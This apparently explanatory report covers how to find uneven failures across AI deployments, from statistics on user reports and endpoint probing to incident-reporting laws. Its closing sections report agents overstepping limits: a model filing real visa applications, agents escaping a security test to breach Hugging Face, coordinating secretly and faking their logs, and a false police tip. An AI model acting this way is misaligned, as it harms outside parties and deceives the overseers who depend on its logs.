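Dai and colleagues suggest also using the method on non-demographic groups, such as batches of a medicine, to find faulty ones. A group could also be a hospital, software version or server pool. Hospital A sent 60 of the 660 reports about the note-taking tool, or 9.1%. It had 20,000 of the 420,000 appointments, or 4.8% of the use, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.9. If A's staff are at most 1.5 times as likely as average to report a problem, then problems overall are at least 1.3 times as common there as average, leaving chance aside. The test can therefore detect the update that doubled every kind of problem, which the PRR did not detect.

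### Sorting reports written in ordinary language

Someone has to decide which reports concern dropped doses before anyone can count them. A doctor might write "forgot the evening metoprolol again" or "med list wrong". A person can read 660 reports in a day or two, but users of a popular chatbot could submit that many in an hour.

Real comments about AI note-taking tools are just as untidy. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 467 comments that doctors at a large US hospital system wrote about a tool made by Abridge. The tool had recorded 50,123 appointments, so doctors commented on fewer than 1% of them. The researchers used software that turns each comment into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then groups comments whose numbers are close. After they removed comments that didn't concern safety, 72 of the remaining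 390 (18.5%) fell into a group about medication errors. That percentage is a share of comments and doesn't show how often the tool made such errors.

On the first attempt, the software treated 148 of the 467 comments as noise and left them ungrouped, although they clearly included safety problems. One group contained 67 comments about sleep medicine. These seemed to come from one prolific sleep specialist, so they don't show that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine. The group remained even after each doctor was limited to ten comments.

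One person who files many reports could mislead the developer about hospital A too. If one doctor wrote 10 of the 12 reports about dropped doses, the interval of 2.2 to 7.4 is far too narrow, because the formula treats the reports as 12 independent observations. In the Abridge data, one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, while 415 of the 470 doctors wrote none. The developer can easily check for this by counting the doctors who report a problem as well as the reports.

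#### How accurate are language models?

Ong and colleagues found that software that sorts reports by their wording was too inaccurate for their study of AI medical devices, but language models have done better on simpler tasks. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini sort 200 incident reports from a region of Sweden. In 192 cases (96%), the model agreed with two pharmacists on whether the report concerned a medication error. In one of the other eight, it mistook the name of a sales catalog for a drug. Agreement fell to 76.5% when the model had to choose the type of error, such as prescribing or dispensing.

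The 96% may overstate how reliable the model would be on ordinary reports. The paper describes the 200 reports as medication error reports, and if most of them were, the model had few chances to raise a false alarm. Only 5% to 6% of the region's ordinary reports concern medication errors. Suppose the model is right 96% of the time about both kinds of report. Among 1,000 ordinary reports, 50 of them about medication errors, it would correctly flag 48 and wrongly flag 38 others, so 44% of the reports it flagged would be about something else.

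Errors like these distort comparisons between hospitals even when the error rates are the same everywhere. If the true shares of dropped-dose reports are 20% at A and 5% elsewhere, a model with 96% accuracy on both kinds of report would produce shares of 22.4% and 8.6%. The PRR would fall from 4.0 to 2.6, and a weaker signal might be missed.

Unequal errors are worse, because they can make equal rates look different. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* used one language model with the same instructions at two hospital systems to find patients who had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. The model found 97% of them at one system and 96% at the other, but it wrongly flagged 2% of the other patients at the first and 7% at the second. Differences in how doctors write could easily cause that gap. If a model sorted complaints with those error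 rates, and 5% of complaints at both places really concerned dropped doses, it would report 6.8% at the first and 11.5% at the second, making dropped doses look 1.7 times as common a complaint at the second.

Duplicate reports are another source of error, because deciding which reports concern the same incident takes judgment. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) notes that editors at the AI Incident Database still matched each new report to an existing incident by hand, and proposes having software suggest the matches.

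Having several models check one another helps remove mistakes. In *One note in three*, one model flagged 5,898 possible errors of high or medium importance in the AI-written notes. Two models from different developers then reviewed them, with a third to break ties, and verified 618, about a tenth of those flagged. A count based on the first model alone would have been mostly false alarms or disputed cases. Krifors and colleagues had their model classify each report and then criticize its own answer, and ran this process three times to produce six verdicts per report. They suggest sending a report to a person when the verdicts split 4–2 or 3–3.

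Models can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they all misread the same hospital's abbreviations. The developer of the note-taking tool should therefore have people read all 60 reports from A and 100 randomly chosen reports from the other hospitals, without knowing which hospital each came from. If the model's error rates differ between the two sets, the developer can correct the counts before calculating any ratio.

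## How is a suspected difference confirmed and explained?

Even after sorting the reports carefully, the developer of the note-taking tool has only a suspicion about hospital A. To test it, the developer can play the same recorded appointments through hospital A's installation and another hospital's, then count the doses each leaves out. Sending the same test inputs to several deployments and comparing the outputs is called *active probing*. The tester checks every output, so the result doesn't depend on how much people use the tool or how readily they complain.

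Most published work on probing concerns language models that several companies host, because anyone can pay to send them questions.

### How a probe detects a change

Stability Monitor, a system built by Leshin and colleagues, checks an endpoint every few hours. Each time, it sends 800 short requests by repeating a fixed set of prompts, and the answers form a *fingerprint* of the endpoint. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, as in the study of doctors' comments on Abridge's tool, so the system can measure how different two answers are.

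It then compares the new fingerprint with an earlier one, prompt by prompt, using *energy distance*:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old answer and a new one) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

Suppose a prompt asks for a color. The old answers were half "red" and half "blue", and the new ones are 80% "red". The distance between two answers is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. An old and a new answer differ 50% of the time, two old answers 50%, and two new ones 32%, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If the new answers were also half and half, the energy distance would be zero, so a model whose answers always varied doesn't look as if it has changed.

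Chance alone will produce some distance between two samples. To find out how much, Stability Monitor uses a *permutation test*. It mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the total distance again. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Because repeated tests cause false alarms, Stability Monitor accumulates evidence with *e-values*. An e-value averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, like the imaginary dollar in the betting test for reports. When the evidence passes a threshold, Stability Monitor records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

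Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they ran themselves, making one change at a time and taking a fingerprint every hour. They could detect a different model family, a newer version, a different serving program and a reduction from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers from the next fingerprint. They needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which would take three days at one fingerprint every four hours.

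They also monitored companies that host Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In November 2025, the system detected a change in nearly every fingerprint of the host DeepInfra, but none at Moonshot's own endpoint. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours, so its requests may have been going to machines that behaved differently from one another. In December, the system correctly flagged a change at another host, Parasail, but could not identify it from outside. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

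### Comparing an endpoint with the published model

An endpoint can be stable over time but wrong from the start. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), a tester can run a copy and use its answers as a reference. The usefulness of this test depends on its *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference, and its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags an endpoint that doesn't differ from the reference.

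*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presented an early version of this test. It measures how closely two answers match by counting the positions at which their text is the same. It then checks whether the endpoint's answers and the reference answers each match their own group more closely than the other group. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. One endpoint differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did.

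The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, generated 100 answers to each prompt on their own copy of the model, scored them by how predictable the wording was and found where the endpoint's answer ranked among them. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so too many answers near one end means the models differ. The prompts are ordinary user questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognize them as a test and send them to the genuine model.

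Both tests have trouble with honest hosts that choose their own settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. A different temperature or a standard system prompt tends to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for that shift. If the host has substituted another model, individual answers remain improbable after the adjustment. In one setup, the method raised an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers remained improbable.

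| Method | What the tester needs | Requests to the endpoint | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | Access to the endpoint | 800 per fingerprint | Four of five kinds of change at the next fingerprint | No rate published |
| Model equality testing | Reference answers | About 250 | Median power of 77% against lower precision and watermarks | 5% by design |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A copy of the model | 100 | Average power of 39–64% for 4-bit versions, 5–13% for 8-bit | 5% by design |
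| API-TAIL | A copy of the model | 200 | Power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when a host swaps the model for 10% of requests | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

The detection figures aren't directly comparable, because each team tested its method on a different task. The figures for the uniformity test, for example, are averages over cases where the share of requests sent to the altered model ranges from 0% to 100%. When Mei and colleagues required all the methods to tolerate the same range of honest settings, the two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions. That result may partly reflect how Mei and colleagues adapted the rival methods, but a test that tolerates more variation does need a larger difference before it raises an alarm.

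API-TAIL can miss substitutions too. Its power never exceeded 7% when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. API-TAIL is also designed to ignore some differences that users might care about. If one host makes every answer more random than another host does, API-TAIL should classify both as honest, while Stability Monitor should eventually detect a difference. The first result is more useful for detecting fraud, and the second for comparing deployments.

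### How much do hosts differ?

Outright substitution seems to be much rarer than milder differences. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints for 13 open models through OpenRouter in October 2026. The test used 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", asked each four times, and cost $7.20 in total. Ninety-two endpoints answered most like the model they claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, and it identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked.

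But 22 endpoints, including the four mismatches, differed significantly from other hosts of the same model. One cause was whether the model reasoned before answering. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned first on at least 99% of requests, three never did, and one did on 38%, so customers of that last endpoint could reasonably disagree about the model's quality.

Moonshot compared hosts on something that matters more to users, whether the model can operate tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent each host 4,000 requests and recorded when the model tried to call a tool and whether the call had the required format. It also scored how closely each host's decisions to call a tool agreed with those of Moonshot's own API. That API didn't fully agree with itself, averaging 84% over repeated runs, so Moonshot set the passing score at 80%. These are some of the results for one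 version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025:

| Host | Tool calls attempted | Correctly formatted | Agreement with Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Customers of Together and Nebius would have complained about different things. On Together, the model tried to use tools about as often as it should, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. On Nebius, it attempted only half as many calls, so an agent might have answered a question about a file without opening it.

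Moonshot isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard. But it has published the test program and half of the test requests, so a host can check the result. The figures are a year old, and hosts may have fixed these problems since.

### What probes exaggerate and what they miss

A statistically clear difference may not matter in practice. The DeepInfra endpoint that seemed to change nearly every time it was fingerprinted was serving the same version of Kimi K2, in the same month, as the endpoint that formatted every tool call correctly in Moonshot's test. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about two-fifths of the variation in accuracy gaps on programming problems. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one host of a Mistral model every time because the host left out the space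 at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the host 21% of the time.

Probes can also be too easy to reveal a difference. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The six that used 8-bit numbers scored 5.5 points lower on a set of math problems and 9 points (about three problems) lower on a math competition, but simple general-knowledge tests can show no gap.

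Some faults appear only after many hours or in unusual conditions. Stability Monitor would have missed the Claude Code bug that began after an hour's break, because its requests are only a few tokens long and would have bypassed Claude Code's harness, where the bug was. Moonshot later added a test with very long answers to catch memory faults and precision losses that do not show up in short answers. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's full set of tests takes about 15 hours on 16 graphics processors, so nobody is likely to run it on every host every few hours.

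Tests can also miss rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, as happened at first with Claude's routing fault, there is a 20% chance that 200 test requests all miss those servers. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn that a provider that knows the test prompts could tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did.

Outsiders can't probe a hospital's installation because it runs on a private network and reads confidential records. The hospital or the developer could test it with invented patient records. But if two hospitals receive the same complete records, the test can't show the effect of slow blood count results, which may be one reason Epic's sepsis model varies between sites. Finding that effect requires data on real patients and their outcomes, from a registry or a study like the one at Michigan.

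### What reports contribute

Testers can use reports to decide which conditions to recreate. Suppose a fault affects 0.25% of ordinary sessions. A tester sampling sessions at random would need about 1,200 for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the tester learns from a user's report that a certain trigger produces the fault half the time, five sessions are enough.

Because the complaint at hospital A was about an omitted evening dose of metoprolol, the developer could record mock appointments in which patients take a drug twice a day. If A's installation then leaves out more doses than another hospital's, the developer has confirmed the suspicion. If both leave out the same number, A's staff may report errors more often, or the recordings may lack something that matters, such as the noise in A's examination rooms. The developer should check with the people who complained before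 closing the case.

Moonshot's tests also began with complaints, in this case from users who got odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company found that many users had the wrong settings for how the model chooses words, so it made its own API enforce the right ones. Some anomalies remained, so it tested other hosts and found widespread differences. Moonshot could not have separated users' mistakes from hosts' faults using the complaints alone, because both produced low scores.

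### Changing one layer at a time

A confirmed difference can have many causes, because two deployments usually differ in several ways. To isolate the cause, an investigator changes one layer, keeps everything else fixed and repeats the test. If hospital A has an older version of the note-taking tool than hospital B and different microphones, the developer can run the same recordings through both versions, then record the same mock appointment with both kinds of microphone. If replacing a layer removes the difference, that layer is probably the cause.

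vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a programmer traced a difference in Kimi K2's behavior on vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers. The model produced only 218 valid tool calls on Moonshot's test, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own API. The programmer suspected the chat template, which converts a conversation into the single piece of text that the model reads, so he or she applied the template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to the model. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights had not changed, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

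vLLM was discarding a setting that adds a marker at the end of the text to indicate where the model's response should begin. Two smaller faults were found later. An empty message put stray code into the text, and vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format. After the fixes, the model made about 1,000 valid tool calls.

More than 300 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. Several commercial hosts used the same weights as Moonshot, but their share of valid calls was about the same as that of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. These hosts may have lacked the component too.

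#### When causes overlap

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, hardware and prompts fixed and changed only the program that ran the model. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school math problems on the reference program and 61.9% on another, Ollama. Testing one change at a time like this can mislead if two faults interact.

Ollama had two hidden defaults that affected the score. Removing an extra marker at the start of the prompt raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off a penalty for repeating words raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to 19.1 points, which is more than the whole gap. Either correction alone may have fixed some of the same questions, so the sum may count those questions twice. Measuring the combined effect requires a test with both corrections applied.

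Other causes did not change scores in a consistent direction. Prefix caching saves work by reusing calculations for text the program has already processed. Turning it off raised the same model's score on 198 science questions by 3.5 points (a net gain of seven questions) on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points (a net loss of one question) on another program.

A more thorough approach is to test every combination. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models on five programs, with six benchmarks and four groups of settings. With random word choice turned off, vLLM's scores nearly matched the reference program's for the Llama and Gemma models, but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for the Qwen model. Anyone who had tested only Llama would have wrongly ruled out vLLM as a cause.

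The design also separated the sources of the variation that users see when they leave every program on its default settings. About 39% came from the program itself, and the rest came from random word choice and differences between the defaults. All three models were tiny by current standards, so the program's share may be quite different for the models most people use.

#### What outsiders can change

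Someone without access to the servers can change only a few parts of a deployment, such as the system prompt and the reasoning setting. This was enough to explain one of the four mismatched endpoints in Parikh's audit. That endpoint, which served Kimi K2.5, charged for 19 more input tokens than other hosts did for the same question. When Parikh supplied a system prompt, the difference fell to one token, which suggests that the host had been adding its own prompt whenever the customer didn't send one. The endpoint's answers also matched those of Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off.

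Parikh could not explain two of the other mismatches, in which the answers resembled those of different models on different days. One of the two involved the API of Mistral, which had developed the model.

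## Who collects reports about AI today, and could they compare deployments?

Testers can use reports to choose which deployments to probe, but only if somebody collects them and records where each failure happened. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect reports about AI, mostly from news stories. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, takes reports from hospitals and clinicians. FLARE-AI, a form that appeared in June 2026, can send one report to many recipients. AI companies have feedback buttons in their products. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some reports.

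The last two columns of the table matter most for comparing deployments.

| System | Who may report | What triggers a report | Does it identify the exact deployment? | Is usage known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm, mostly from news stories | Rarely | No |
| OECD monitor | Mostly gathered from news | Harm or hazard in the news | Rarely | No |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Any flaw, hazard or incident | Model and version; session number optional | No |
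| ECRI | Health care staff and organizations | Suspected AI error, including near misses | Only if the reporter or an investigator supplies it | No |
| Companies' feedback buttons | Users of the product | Anything | Often, but only the company can see it | Yes, to the company |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Depends on the final template | Depends on the final template |
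| California's SB 53 | Developers must, the public may | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers | Nearly the same as in California | Not required | Not required |
| US federal practices (October 2026) | Developers, voluntarily | An agent breaks through its controls or nearly does | Detailed logs, but of systems in training or testing | No |

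Only the companies' own feedback systems do well in both of the last two columns, and outsiders cannot see what they contain.

### Incidents from the news

In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed five incidents. Four were about people who reportedly used technology to hurt others: two police officers who tracked women with license-plate readers, a man who made fake sexual images of a former neighbor, and an attacker who planned a stabbing with ChatGPT's help. The fifth was about a medical note-taking tool that wrongly recorded that an Australian patient took psychedelic mushrooms.

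An error like that could easily be more common in some clinics than in others. News coverage is good evidence that a failure can happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often. This error reached the database because the patient spoke to ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. If the tool made the same mistake about ten more patients, reporters would have little reason to write ten more stories.

The date an entry was added can also be misleading. Editors added one of the police stories in September 2026, though a local news station had published it in October 2022. A chart of entries by the month they were added would partly reflect when editors were active.

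The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also covers events that could have led to harm, but it has the same weakness because it relies on the same kind of source.

### FLARE-AI and the forms it tries to connect

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting channels before building their own. OpenAI's form for security flaws has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organization, has 53. Only three channels allow anonymous reports. Five, including Google's and Anthropic's, accept only security problems, so a programmer couldn't use them to report that an agent has started editing files without reading them.

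The OECD has also designed a common reporting form. It covers more kinds of information than any of the other 11 channels, but in 2025 the public could not yet use it. A few governments, including the Dutch government, were using it to share information internally.

The most important finding for comparing deployments is that most reporting channels ask only for the model's name or leave other details to free text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they also need the model's version, the user's location and the access channel, which might be the developer's own website, its API or another firm's product. During the Claude faults of August 2025, reports with only the model's name would have listed "Sonnet 4" for both Anthropic's and Amazon's customers, so nobody reading them could have seen that Amazon's customers had almost no trouble.

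FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the flaw. The third asks about sexual images of children, and a "yes" leads to guidance on which authorities to contact, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine which later questions appear. Of up to 30 fields, only six are required. The reporter can then download the report or choose which developers, security agencies and databases to send it to.

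The optional fields include a session identifier, which a company can use to find the conversation in its own records. A dissatisfied Claude Code user gave Anthropic five session identifiers, which show how useful this can be.

However, a form can easily fail to record which deployment a report concerns, as the paper's sample report shows. It lists the affected system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The system label combines three ways of reaching the model, although the developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted had specifically asked for such channels to be distinguished.

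FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports. This protects reporters and avoids creating a stockpile of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. But if 30 users of one product send their reports to different recipients, nobody has all 30. The recipients would have to pool their copies, which the common format should make easier.

Another difficulty is that merging repeated reports could erase the evidence needed to compare deployments. Some security researchers worried that near-identical reports would flood the system, and they suggested software that recognizes similar ones. This is sensible for security flaws, since a second report of the same flaw adds little. But if the software merged hospital A's 12 reports of dropped doses into one, the pattern would be lost unless it kept the count and the site of each.

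It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI will increase reporting. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, none of them a hospital, and watched security researchers file reports using an early version, but they have not yet measured reporting rates.

### ECRI's network for health care

ECRI has collected reports about medical devices since 1972 and now also accepts reports about AI. Health care providers and their staff can report any suspected AI error, whether or not it reached a patient. This is broader than the reporting requirement for MAUDE, under which hospitals don't have to report harmless malfunctions.

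ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and may publish an alert, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. People who hear back are probably more willing to report again. An investigator can also ask which version and settings a hospital was using, details that the FDA's form often lacks.

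ECRI asked 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Of these, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to show how often AI goes wrong in hospitals, but the largest group was unsure, and many in it hold jobs that involve tracking errors.

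ECRI points out that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs, or how often those outputs reach patients. Having too few reports is an equally serious obstacle. Suppose that one in ten of the dropped-dose reports about the note-taking tool also went to ECRI. Over six months, ECRI would receive about one from hospital A and three from all the other hospitals. Hospital A has 4.8% of the appointments, so even if reports were no more frequent there than elsewhere, the chance that at least one of four would come from there is about 18%. ECRI's four reports would therefore not give it the clear signal that the developer had from all 42.

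ECRI can still investigate a single odd report more credibly than the developer can, because it has no commercial interest in the answer.

### Feedback buttons and status pages

A company that runs its own product is in the best position to compare deployments. With Codex's rebuilt feedback command, for example, OpenAI could trace complaints to particular hardware. It also knew how many sessions each group of machines had handled, so it could calculate a complaint rate for each group.

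This works less well when the model runs inside another company's product. A programmer who uses Claude through Cursor, a code editor, may complain to Cursor, which doesn't know which server produced the response. The developer of an open model may hear nothing about a copy running on somebody else's machines.

Status pages send information from the company to its users. On October 27, 2026, for example, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced that the company was investigating a potential issue and listed three affected parts of its API. The first notice did not specify which customers had the problem. According to the page, its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ. Such averages can hide a fault that affects few requests, so a status page that reports no problem is weak evidence that the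 service is working properly for a particular customer.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

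- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
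- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The public can report such incidents too. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the Cal OES website, links to a confidential portal for both developers and the public. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. A report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. An ordinary user would struggle to give the reasons, which often depend on facts that only the company knows.

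The law does not require a report to include the model's version, the host or the place. Reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year, but it will not help anyone compare deployments. Developers must give the public a way to contact them, but they do not have to count or disclose the messages they receive.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours and use essentially California's definition of an incident. New York has also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce its law.

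#### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is broader, because it covers "high-risk" systems regardless of how much computing power went into them. According to the law firm Jones Walker, their providers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity and type. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, announced draft guidance and a reporting template. At the time, the duty was due to begin in August 2026. The draft explains what counts as a serious incident and how the duty fits with other EU reporting rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

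In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, incident reporting will now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The first group includes AI used in hiring, education and credit, and the second includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

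Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so that description doesn't include it. But those sections determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has practically nothing to cover until they apply.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

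#### The US federal process

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent escapes its controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a reporting process that the White House began to build in October 2026. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and chose Emil Michael, a defense official, to design a way to do so. The day after his appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or test advanced agents.

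The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause was a hostile instruction planted by someone else. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and look for the root cause.

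One of Anthropic's models, for example, was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Logs of such an episode would be far more detailed than any customer's complaint. But they would record an agent crossing a boundary during a test, which doesn't happen when a model is simply worse at its job for some customers.

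### The Hugging Face breach

California's threshold for a report is high. In the summer of 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, and the agents faked parts of their activity logs. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

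Three of the four categories don't fit, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Deception is the closest match, since hidden messages and fake logs are ways around monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one tested hacking skill. The remaining question is whether the agents' behavior showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe, and reasonable people could differ on that. The developer answers it first, because it has the duty to report.

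The outcome under European law was less clear. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In November, the Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Whether OpenAI had to report is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a reportable incident arguably didn't cover the breach, because it caused no death, injury or serious property damage, violated no fundamental rights and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

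#### The case for narrow thresholds

California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. An analysis for the California Assembly similarly describes the purpose as tracking "severe or high-risk events". This narrow scope has some merit, because an agency that receives too many reports can overlook a dangerous one. At NHTSA, the only person reading vehicle complaints had just seconds for each.

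Legal risk is another argument. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. If companies must file many such reports, they may write less in each one or look less hard for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it never starts for incidents the company doesn't find.

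Another Anthropic incident shows how much timely reporting depends on detection. In July 2026, one of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay of about two months. Anthropic would probably still have met a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery.

#### The case for broader reporting

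*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that near misses should be reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an action to a particular agent. To encourage candor, it proposes that governments try out legal protection for companies that report early, which would partly answer the concern about lawsuits.

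GovAI says the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents broke into and the developers' own announcements. SB 53's high reporting threshold also makes compliance impossible to judge, because so few incidents qualify that the state will receive almost no reports whether companies obey the law or ignore it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

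California's legislators chose this threshold deliberately. They weakened a provision on hacking so that it applies only when someone suffers physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The governor's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated, but the law's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

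GovAI has the better argument about events like the Hugging Face breach. The agents did most of what lawmakers feared, short of hurting anyone, and the breaches disclosed so far would hardly overwhelm an agency. But a lower threshold for frontier developers would do little to help compare deployments. Most of GovAI's proposals concern how an agent behaves before release or inside the company. The rule on preserving data would probably help most, because without records nobody can work out later which configuration a user had.

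In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a law based on training costs can't account for agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and the setting in which they work. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download and run locally could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. The developer of an open model can't observe what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every company between the developer and the user.

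They also want less burdensome ways to report, common standards and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The case for independent collection is strong where the company that knows most about a fault also has the most to lose from publishing it. An outside body would receive more reports from more places, but it would still need the companies' records to interpret them.

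### Would small, uneven failures reach any of these systems?

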